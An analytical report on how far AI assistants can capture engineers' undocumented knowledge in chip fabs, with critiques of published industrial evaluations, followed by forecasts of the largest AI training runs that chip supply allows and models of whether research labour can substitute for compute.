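For the Chinese prototype, the reported problem looks like a missing supplier. If the Shenzhen team could install a set of Zeiss mirrors and the machine then printed well, that would confirm it. The next question would be how much the mirror factory relies on undocumented knowledge held by its small specialist workforce. The Chinese institute's generous salaries have not closed the gap, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle. Time may be, since each mirror takes months to make and every failed attempt adds months more. A forecaster who checks only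 whether the final assembler has the know-how will miss shortages of it further up the supply chain.

### Measuring the undocumented share inside one fab

A chipmaker can get a direct estimate by reviewing faults its engineers have already solved. For each fault, a reviewer checks whether the records contained the answer on the day the fault appeared. If they didn't, the reviewer works out where the answer came from. The table uses invented figures for 100 faults.

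| Source of the answer | Faults | Days of production lost |
|---|---|---|
| Existing records | 50 | 50 |
| Unwritten knowledge | 20 | 40 |
| Perception or manual skill | 10 | 20 |
| Scattered knowledge | 12 | 60 |
| New experiments | 8 | 130 |
| Total | 100 | 300 |

Half of the faults required undocumented knowledge to solve, but they caused five-sixths of the lost production. If the engineers had written down everything in the second row, they could have solved 70% of the faults from records, but those faults account for only 30% of the lost days. An AI assistant relying on this fab's records would face the same limits. The eight faults that required new experiments caused more lost production than any other group, and interviewing engineers could not have solved them in advance.

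The reviewer also needs to include unsolved faults, or the share of undiscovered knowledge will be too low. Asking engineers to estimate the shares from memory is quicker but much less reliable. Collins warned against asking people directly where their tacit knowledge came from, because they pick it up the way they learn a language, without noticing each lesson.

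## Judging an AI assistant that claims to pass on engineers' expertise

An AI assistant limited to the fab's records could have solved only half the faults in the hypothetical review. Some software companies claim that their products already preserve experts' undocumented knowledge too. Whether this claim is plausible depends first on where the assistant gets its knowledge.

### Where the knowledge comes from

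Most assistants search a firm's manuals and fault reports. Software engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), and it works in four steps:

1. The software cuts the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When an engineer asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers.
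3. It sends those passages to a language model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, ideally with links to the passages so that the engineer can check it.

Searching for similar text often fails on machine faults because a symptom and its cause may have no words in common. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the German engineering company Bosch, where a station kept producing bad welds even after someone replaced its electrodes. The search may return more advice about electrodes, but finding the cause requires tracing the fault from a misplaced weld to a gripper and then to a failing cylinder.

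A firm can instead train a language model further on its own documents, which can teach the model the firm's jargon. *Golden-Retriever* (2024), which describes a search system for industrial documents, lists several drawbacks: the training is expensive, it can overwrite what the model learned earlier, and the model may fail to apply new facts in a different form. When a recipe changes, the firm has to train the model further, rather than just add a new document as it would with a search system.

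Software can also collect knowledge from people. *Expert Mind* (2026), a design for the energy industry, turns interviews and recordings of experts thinking aloud into a chatbot that colleagues can question. It proposes an evaluation but reports no results. An assistant may also do the interviewing. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), a software agent questioned one simulated employee after another to reconstruct the description of a data table. It recovered 94.9% of the information, often without reaching the employee who originally had it. Real experts are harder to interview because they may be busy, unwilling to talk or unable to explain what they do.

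Another approach is to record how experts solve problems and let a model infer the rules they follow. An assistant can also read sensor data and images from the machines. But *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) points out that it may take expert knowledge to explain why the events recorded in logs happened.

| Source | Undocumented knowledge it could reach | What it misses |
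|---|---|---|
| Searching records | Scattered facts, if each team has written down its part | Anything nobody recorded |
| Further training on company text | Much the same | Anything nobody recorded, and recent changes |
| Interviewing experts | Unwritten facts, and scattered ones if it asks enough people | What experts cannot or will not say |
| Recording how experts solve problems | Unwritten rules, and judgement that shows in their decisions | What they saw or heard before deciding |
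| Reading machine data | Signs that experts notice by eye or ear, and clues to undiscovered facts | Anything no sensor measures |

A microphone could pick up the sound of a failing pump if an engineer had labelled enough recordings. But sensor data would not have revealed the effect of Intel's cooling hoses unless somebody had also recorded their lengths. Even then, the data would show only that hose length and faults were correlated, and engineers would still need an experiment to confirm the cause.

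### Learning from what experts do

If experts know more than they can say, a model might learn more from their decisions than from their explanations. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They gave 320 short conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each included a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. The model then wrote guidance describing how the experts decided what to say. The researchers compared this guidance with a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

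They recruited 500 people who had never tutored maths and kept 456 after excluding those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. Each person replied to five new mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts'.

| Guidance given to novices | Gap to the experts, in points |
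|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by the model without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by the model from the conversations | −0.09 |

The guidance from the conversations closed the gap. It also did significantly better than the experts' own account, but only in how caring the replies were. The two did not differ reliably in usefulness, which would matter more in a fab. The model's guidance told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as one of many options. Novices may have done better partly because the model's instructions were easier to follow. GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and scored the replies.

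Tutoring suits this method because the conversation contains nearly all the information the tutor had. A maintenance record, by contrast, may show only that a technician replaced a pump. To learn her judgement from such records, a model would also need information on what she noticed, which other causes she considered and why she ruled them out.

### Assistants built for chip companies

Nvidia's ChipNeMo (2023), an early and often-cited example, is for chip design. Nvidia trained general language models further on its internal design documents and code, then used them to answer engineers' questions, write scripts for design software and summarise bug reports. Designers work mostly with files that a computer can read and check, so the results are weak evidence about how well such an assistant would work in a fab, where a fault may come from a worn part or a contaminated gas line.

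*SemiKong* (2024) further trained a model for chip manufacture on a large collection of semiconductor texts, concentrating on etching. Such texts can teach a model how etching works in general, but not the quirks of one fab's machines. A year later, a team that included an engineer from the German chipmaker Infineon judged that specialised models like SemiKong were still premature, and instead built an assistant that searches the company's records.

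*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes an assistant for failure analysis, the laboratory work of finding out why a chip is defective. A language model breaks the engineer's question into steps and chooses a tool for each. It can search past cases and the company's wiki, or run image software to look for holes in a chip's plastic casing.

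The team tried many versions of the assistant on 15 questions, with more than 2,000 runs in total. The best version scored 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and most averaged between 2 and 3. Because the lowest mark is 1, a score of 3.6 is 65% of the way up the scale. Choosing the best of many versions on the same 15 questions tends to inflate its score. Mixtral 8x7B, the language model that ran the best version, also graded the answers, and no engineers took part in the test.

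In early trials, answer quality depended less on the assistant's design than on how clear the question was and whether the information was available. Extra tools for reasoning about causes brought no consistent benefit. The models tested are now old, and newer ones would probably read the records better, but they could not supply facts that the records lacked. *Toward a Failure Analysis Chatbot with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fichtenkamm, Kofler and colleagues, 2025) describes a related Infineon project that set out to deal with company records spread across databases, shared folders and wikis in different formats.

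A model can pick out the wrong part of the documents even when they contain the answer. Qian, Yi and colleagues (2026) wrote the 200 test questions in *FAB-Bench* from research papers, patents and industry standards on chipmaking. Their company, FutureFab.AI, has a commercial interest in the field. The three main models scored between 0.47 and 0.69 out of 1 when they could read only about 4,000 tokens at a time. All three scored about 0.87 at 28,000 tokens, but two of them did worse at 32,000.

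One question was about the voltage used in a pulsed method of etching the metal ruthenium. In the documents, the range was 600–1,200 volts for the pulsed method and 60–100 volts for a continuous one. One model answered correctly, but the other two answered 50–150 and 10–50 volts. The model that answered 10–50 volts still scored 0.90 for its use of the documents, so an answer can draw heavily on its sources and be badly wrong. This is a particular danger in a fab, where the records include many versions of similar recipes.

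*SemiFA* (2026) comes closer to what an engineer sees, because it combines images of defects with readings from the equipment to write failure reports. But fabs keep their inspection data secret, so its test set consists mainly of maps showing where the faulty chips lie on a wafer, and *SemiFA* has no measured results for microscope images. The system also draws on its completed reports for later answers, so a wrong diagnosis could spread to similar cases if nobody checks the reports.

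An assistant that trains new staff has an easier task. *AI-Powered LLM for Semiconductor Knowledge Sharing*, a talk abstract by Yo-Ping Huang, a professor at National Taipei University of Technology, describes an assistant that answers new employees' questions from a company's manuals, guidelines and training slides. Huang argues that these materials are long and hard to navigate, so trainees keep interrupting senior engineers. The abstract gives no test results. If the assistant works, it will save the senior engineers time, but it will pass on only what someone has already written down. The questions it cannot answer could be just as valuable as its answers, because the company could use them to decide what to ask its experts to write down.

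### Eight months on a Bosch production line

Bosch has tested an assistant for much longer than any of these chip companies, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe the production line it was tested on as a chip fab. For each past fault, the system stores facts such as the station, symptom, component and error code, and the links between them. It breaks a new question into the same kinds of facts and scores each past fault by how well its facts match those in the question. Bosch's experts gave the symptom 40% of the weight, the component and error code 15% each, and the station, process and line 10% each. The system then combines the resulting ranking with rankings from two text-matching methods.

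On 26 questions prepared with experts, the new system ranked the right record first 25 times, compared with 16 for Bosch's earlier search method. Without its two text-matching methods, it did so only 18 times. An expert marked the answers to 23 of the questions and gave the new system 84% of the available marks, compared with 45% for the old one. Every question came from a document that contained the answer, so the test measured how well the system found documented knowledge.

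By April 2026 the assistant had given 10,664 answers on a working production line. Users reported 529 of them as unsatisfactory, and experts confirmed that 400 of these were wrong. Nobody checked the other 10,135 answers, so Zhang and colleagues give 3.75% as the confirmed error rate and 96.25% as an upper limit on accuracy.

They take these figures as a sign that the assistant met its target of 70% accuracy, though they accept that only a further study could verify this. But 96% is only an upper limit, so accuracy could still have been below 70%. The answers in the earlier test lost 16% of the marks, so users may have missed many errors, unless the production-line questions were easier.

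Checking a random sample would settle the matter cheaply. Suppose experts checked 300 of the unreported answers and found 30 wrong:

unreported errors: 10% × 10,135 ≈ 1,010

all errors: 400 + 1,010 ≈ 1,410

error rate: 1,410 ÷ 10,664 ≈ 13%

The assistant has also helped Bosch find gaps in its records. A dashboard lists the stations where users ask questions that match no past fault, and the station with the most had 72. Experts can then write answers to the most common questions. This is a practical way to collect unwritten knowledge, because experts write down only what somebody has needed.

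### What factory operators shared and withheld

Whether workers will contribute to such a system is a separate question. Researchers at Delft University of Technology spent two years studying it at two European factories that make detergents. Kernan Freire, He and colleagues (2024), in *Factory Operators’ Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*, analysed 251 comments from 40 participants, mostly operators and managers. The researchers tried four versions:

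- a researcher playing the part of the assistant over a headset;
- a text chatbot connected to a simulated production line;
- a phone app with live machine data and a language model; and
- a chatbot that searched factory documents and operators' own reports of how they had fixed problems.

In the last version, operators could record a problem by asking "why" repeatedly until they reached its root cause. A language model checked the reasoning, and an authorised employee had to approve the report before others could see it.

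Operators had useful knowledge that was missing from the manuals. One restarted a filling machine by pouring water over a canister. Others knew which products foamed and had to run more slowly. One participant estimated that each team lost about half an hour a day on problems that somebody had already solved. Most operators supported sharing solutions, especially those who were less experienced or who trained others.

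One experienced operator doubted that shared advice would help, because conditions changed constantly and everyone had their own technique. Another said that uploading documents was not his job. Managers wanted detailed reports and a single best method, while operators wanted to enter as little as possible. The factories' existing reporting system got little use, partly because operators found it unreliable, and some work instructions dated from 2003 or 2004.

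Surveillance caused the strongest resistance. One version used cameras to track where people stood so the assistant could offer relevant suggestions. The workers' council had approved the cameras, but one operator refused to take part and somebody covered a camera with a sticker. Participants also worried that wrong advice could be dangerous in a factory full of chemicals, that the information would go out of date, and that a few bad experiences would discourage people from using the assistant.

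Most tests lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so the study is better evidence of what workers thought than of how much the assistant helped. The researchers also concentrated on knowledge that people can easily put into words. In his dissertation on the same project, *LLM-Powered Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing among Factory Operators* (2025), Kernan Freire concluded that the tool was useful but inferior to a human expert.

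### Why customer support may be a poor guide to fabs

The best evidence that an assistant can spread expertise comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents became only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

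The software had learned from past chats which replies tended to work. Novices who used it began to write more like the best agents, and they kept some of their improvement when the software was down. The researchers concluded that it had spread the practices of better workers.

Expertise is harder for an AI assistant to learn and pass on in a fab than in customer support. A support chat contains almost everything the agent knows about the problem, whereas a fab engineer also relies on what she sees and hears at the machine. The customer soon shows whether the agent's answer worked, but the engineer may wait weeks for the wafers that show whether she was right. The support company also had millions of similar conversations to learn from. A serious fault in a fab may happen only once, and a rise in yield can have many causes, so it is harder to tell which engineer's method was best.

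Spreading the best engineers' practices also can't solve problems that those engineers don't understand. An assistant that brought every novice up to the level of the best engineer would barely reduce the production lost to faults that require new experiments, which caused the largest losses in the invented review. The result from customer support is more likely to carry over to routine maintenance, where the same faults return and the outcome is clear within hours.

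### Barriers inside a chip company

Secrecy limits what information an assistant can connect. If it can search every team's records, it can link a supplier's new cleaning chemical to a fault in another department. But anyone who gained access to it could collect secrets much faster than the TSMC engineer who photographed documents from colleagues' screens. If the assistant shows each engineer only the files she is already allowed to read, it is safer but will miss many of these links. As a compromise, it could tell her which team to contact without revealing what that team's records contain. Toolmakers also may not want a chipmaker's software to learn how their machines work inside.

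Maintenance records may also be too shallow to explain a fault. According to *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025), they have little connection to how the system works unless somebody writes that connection down. For instance, a record that a technician replaced a valve does not explain why the valve failed. Also, some key procedures at Bosch exist only in images, which its assistant cannot yet use.

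Experts often have little reason to help, because they do the work of writing down what they know while novices and managers get most of the benefit. An expert who is valued for knowing things that others do not may also fear for her position. Xerox had some success with this problem long before language models, with a system called Eureka that let service engineers share repair tips. The company involved the engineers in designing it, and Kernan Freire and colleagues cite estimates that it saved Xerox $100 million. This suggests that a company can get experts to share if it makes contributing easy and useful to them.

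A wrong answer can do far more damage on a production line than in a chat. Suppose each right answer saves one hour, and each wrong answer an engineer acts on wastes 50 hours of production (invented figures). One harmful error then cancels the savings from 50 right answers, so the assistant does more harm than good once harmful errors exceed about 2% of its answers. If it were wrong 3.75% of the time, engineers would have to catch about half of its errors before acting on them just to break even.

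### A test that a chipmaker could run

To test the assistant fairly, the company picks a past date, removes every later record from the assistant's files and tests it on faults that appeared after that date. It also removes earlier documents that someone edited after the fault to include the solution. The test should include faults whose answers were missing from the records, in about the same proportion as in a review of solved faults.

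The company then gives the faults to novices. Each novice works on some with the assistant and on others with ordinary search of the same records, in random order, so that differences in ability even out. Novices can ask for any measurement engineers took at the time. Experts judge each diagnosis without knowing which tool the novice used, and note any proposed action that would have damaged wafers or equipment or injured people. The company records the time to a correct diagnosis and counts an unsolved fault as taking the full time allowed, because leaving it out would make a tool that solves only easy faults look fast.

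The table gives invented results for 100 attempts with each tool.

| Source of the answer | Attempts with each tool | Solved with ordinary search | Solved with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | 50 | 34 | 45 |
| Unwritten knowledge | 20 | 6 | 9 |
| Perception or manual skill | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Scattered knowledge | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| New experiments | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 62 |

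The assistant solved 17 more faults, but 11 of those had answers in the existing records, so it was mainly a better search tool. A company that looked only at the totals would overestimate how much undocumented expertise the assistant had passed on.

The test also needs enough attempts. With 100 for each tool, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 percentage points. Measuring rare harmful errors takes even more attempts. If none occurred in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which is above the break-even point in the earlier example. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 attempts with no harmful errors.

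To test whether a novice would notice a strange sound or fit a part correctly, the company needs a trial on working machines, because these skills cannot be tested with past faults on paper. The assistant would be available on some shifts or machines, chosen at random.

The last part of the test begins after an expert has left. The company compares how long faults last on her machines before and after her departure, and does the same for similar machines whose expert stayed. If she is still employed, the company can get an early indication by having nobody call her for a month. Switching the assistant off for a few days would show whether the novices had learned anything themselves. The company should repeat the test a year later, because machines and recipes change and the expert will no longer be there to correct the records.

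None of the studies described here tested what happened after an expert left, and none counted harmful errors in this way. The table compares them on the other points.

| Study | Cases | Compared novices with and without the tool? | Measured time to solve a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch (Zhang and colleagues) | 26 questions with answers in the records, then live use | No | No |
| Infineon (Dobrovsky and colleagues) | 15 questions | No | No, only the software's running time |
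| FAB-Bench (Qian and colleagues) | 200 questions from papers, patents and standards | No | No |
| Tutoring (Cho and colleagues) | New pupils' mistakes | Yes | No |
| Detergent factories (Kernan Freire and colleagues) | Set tasks and operators' recent problems | No | No |
| Customer support (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Live chats | Yes | Yes |

The two studies that compared novices with and without an assistant took place outside factories. For chipmaking, there is reasonable evidence that assistants can find documented answers, but hardly any that they pass on experts' undocumented knowledge.

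In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training*, David Park, head of marketing at the software company Tignis, describes a system in which senior engineers write down the rules they use to spot problems in a fab. If a rule is triggered ten years later, he says, an engineer can see what its author, who left long ago, was looking for. This could well preserve unwritten rules that experts can state, but Park gives no test results. A chipmaker considering such a product could ask how many rules have been triggered since their authors left, and how often engineers using them found the right cause sooner than colleagues without them.

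## Turning a chip limit into a forecast of AI progress

For the next few years, wafers, packaging and lithography machines will largely determine how many accelerators the world can install, even if AI speeds up fab construction a little. To predict AI progress from that number, a forecaster has to estimate how large the training runs can be and how much AI capability depends on their size rather than on better methods.

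### From the world's chips to one training run

The calculation multiplies four quantities:

largest run = chips installed worldwide × one developer's share × share of its chips used for the run × FLOP per chip

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, 10–15% of those in use. Suppose it gave a third of them to one run. In 100 days at 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so:

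1.7 million × ⅓ × 3.5 × 10^21 ≈ 2 × 10^27 FLOP

This is about four times the largest run that Epoch AI lists, the one for xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26.

The third number is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* splits AI's electricity use roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of a developer's research and training compute. If serving users takes a third of all the developer's compute, training gets about 7% of the total, and OpenAI's run shrinks to 4 × 10^26.

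The next table applies the same method to future chip supply. It starts from the 20 million sold and adds the chips that the N3 wafer estimates allow, which is 20–22 gigawatts made in 2026 and 30–33 made in 2027. For 2028 and 2029 it assumes that AI gets half the world's EUV machine time. Each gigawatt of chips made in 2026 or 2027 counts as 2 million H100-equivalents, and that number rises by 30% a year afterwards. OpenAI's data centres held about 0.9 million per gigawatt at the end of 2025, but many of those were older chips. The table also assumes that one developer has 20% of the total and uses a third of that for a single 100-day run. The last column extends Grok 4's figure at the recent growth rate of five times a year.

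| Middle of year | Chips available, in H100-equivalents | Largest run, FLOP | Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 62 million | 1.4 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| 2028 | 125 million | 2.9 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^28 |
| 2029 | 283 million | 6.5 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^29 |
| 2030 | 543 million | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.6 × 10^30 |

On these assumptions, chip supply allows the recent trend to continue until about 2027. After that, the largest training run roughly doubles each year, and by 2030 it is about a twelfth of the size the trend would require.

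Sales data give a rough check on the first two rows. Sales in 2025 were about 13 million H100-equivalents. If they grew 2.5 times a year from there, the rate Epoch AI found, the total would reach 137 million by the end of 2027, close to the table's 125 million.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most for the 2028 figure of 2.9 × 10^28.

| Assumption | Low case | Result | High case | Result |
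|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026–27 | 20% fewer | 2.4 × 10^28 | 20% more | 3.4 × 10^28 |
| Developer's share of the world's chips | 10% | 1.4 × 10^28 | 40% | 5.8 × 10^28 |
| Share of its chips used for the run | 7% | 0.6 × 10^28 | 80% | 6.9 × 10^28 |
| Length of the run | 2 months | 1.7 × 10^28 | 9 months | 7.8 × 10^28 |

Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would also double the result. A 20% error in the wafer forecast therefore matters much less than not knowing how developers divide their chips. Forecasters often assume that a developer's largest training run uses all of its chips.

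The 2028 run needs about 8.3 million H100-equivalents working together. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site was 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and has doubled every seven months since. If that continued, one site could hold just enough by mid-2028, about 8.4 million. The record for electrical power has doubled only every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the faster growth in computing power depends on each new generation of chips doing more work per watt.

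### How training outgrew chip supply

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Training compute could grow faster than the stock because the leading developers were taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

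That can't continue for long. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. If a chip shortage limited the world's total to growing 2.5 times a year, they would reach 80% in three years. If the total only doubled each year, they would reach it in two.

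Developers can also increase training compute by running their chips for longer. The length of notable training runs grew by about 20% a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*. Extending a run from 100 days to nine months would multiply its compute by 2.7, but developers have little reason to go much further, because better methods appear while a long run is still using the old ones.

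Once a developer has used up these gains, its training compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require AI investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If investment stayed flat, training compute would still grow, but more slowly.

Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its first cluster of 100,000 H100s in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, and Meta's planned site of over 1.5 gigawatts will take four to five years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A forecaster who extends a trend set by small, quickly built clusters may therefore expect larger ones too early.

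### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, two years on

In 2024, Epoch AI examined four possible limits to see whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
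| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays as data passes through the model | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 27 megawatts for a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. The larger run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts.

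The study uses the figure of 100 million H100-equivalents in two ways. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs almost 20 million, so if one developer gets 20% of supply, the whole world needs about 100 million. But in the study's median projection for chip production, 100 million are available for a single run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Confusing the worldwide total with the amount available for one run changes the forecast about fivefold.

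Several of the study's assumptions can be compared with evidence from 2026.

| | Assumed in 2024 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | About 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, growing 60% a year (about 87,000 by the end of 2026) | Estimates of 106,000 to 130,000 |
| AI's share of advanced wafers | About 20% of the total through 2030 | Just under 60% of N3 |
| AI data centres in the US | About 30 gigawatts in total by 2030 | About 20 gigawatts added in 2026 alone, by Patel's forecast |
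| First limit to bind | Power, then chips | Chips, for the largest US cloud companies |

The study underestimated how fast the industry would expand. It based its power forecast on the plans of utilities and independent analysts, and called the forecast conservative because a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power. In 2024 the H100 used only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity, so wafers looked plentiful. Epoch AI treated the use of all TSMC's advanced-node capacity for AI chips as a hypothetical upper bound. TSMC's 3-nanometre node, N3, is now moving towards that level, and AI is expected to take 86% of its capacity in 2027.

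The Epoch AI study's main conclusion has held up better than its ordering of the limits. The chip-supply table gives 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP for mid-2030, assuming a 100-day run and 16-bit arithmetic. With the longer runs and 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI assumed, the same chips could exceed 2 × 10^29 FLOP. A year after the study, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still described continued growth on trend as feasible, but listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might slow.

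### Whether researchers can replace chips

Developers also use chips to test ideas for better algorithms. If AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers, they might find enough improvements to make up for a shortage of chips, unless the experiments themselves needed more chips. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the *CES production function* (constant elasticity of substitution):

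F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here F is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour from people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. With compute fixed, adding labour can raise output without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1.

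Take σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, which makes ρ = −1:

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

With K = L = 1, output is 1. As L grows, 0.5/L shrinks towards zero and F approaches 2K, so unlimited labour at most doubles output. The table shows the same case for other values of σ.

| Research labour, with compute fixed at 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
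| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The ceiling is higher when σ is just below 1. At σ = 0.8, unlimited labour could raise output 16-fold. The ceiling also applies to the pace of research, so even at σ = 0.5, algorithms could improve up to twice as fast year after year.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy more of it per employee, and σ measures the size of that response. Their first estimate is σ = 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute.

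Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. If a new idea has to be tested at nearly the scale of the newest model, the number of useful experiments is research compute divided by training compute. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

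The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while training runs grew. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute replaced labour. But the cost of one frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which is what we would expect if they could not replace those experiments with people.

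The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Whitfill and colleagues based their one-tenth share on an Epoch AI estimate that most of OpenAI's compute in the same year went to experiments. The two papers share an author but make opposite assumptions about whether OpenAI used more compute for research or for training in 2024.

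The first estimate is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 if the data begin in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as giving similar results, but 0.89 implies a ceiling, unlike the original estimate. It is hard to rule out either case from these estimates.

### Faster progress on the same chips

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

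Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks with no additional AI researchers. Each also has to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find, so Tadepalli calculates how many times each doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if both numbers exceed 1.

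For efficiency, he divides its growth rate by that of research staff:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

For capability he gets 3.45, mainly because the tasks AI can complete have quickly become longer. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45–2.52 for efficiency and 0.60–8.22 for capability. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the lower of the two numbers in 80% of cases, and learning its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

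This result doesn't justify dismissing a chip shortage, because Tadepalli's model counts only the compute needed to run AI researchers. It leaves out limits from training compute and experiments, and he calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, research could stall for lack of experiments even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

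The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, puts more weight on the quality of AI researchers. According to Tadepalli, its 2025 forecast treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weaker researchers can replace a better one, but it also gives a prominent role to AI with superhuman *research taste*, the ability to choose which directions to pursue. A researcher who chose better experiments would learn more from the same chips, which would ease a shortage of experimental compute unless every promising idea still needed a test at full scale.

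### What slower compute growth would delay

Whitfill and colleagues connect compute to a measure of what AI can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

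In their model, compute helps in two ways. It allows larger training runs, and it allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms:

growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here e is a constant. They assume that algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of the time horizon. Software alone cannot drive an acceleration in this model, because adding researchers does not speed up algorithmic progress. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

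They tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each a set of models of different sizes trained with the same methods. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how much data each model had. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. Because they tested only two families, they consider the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

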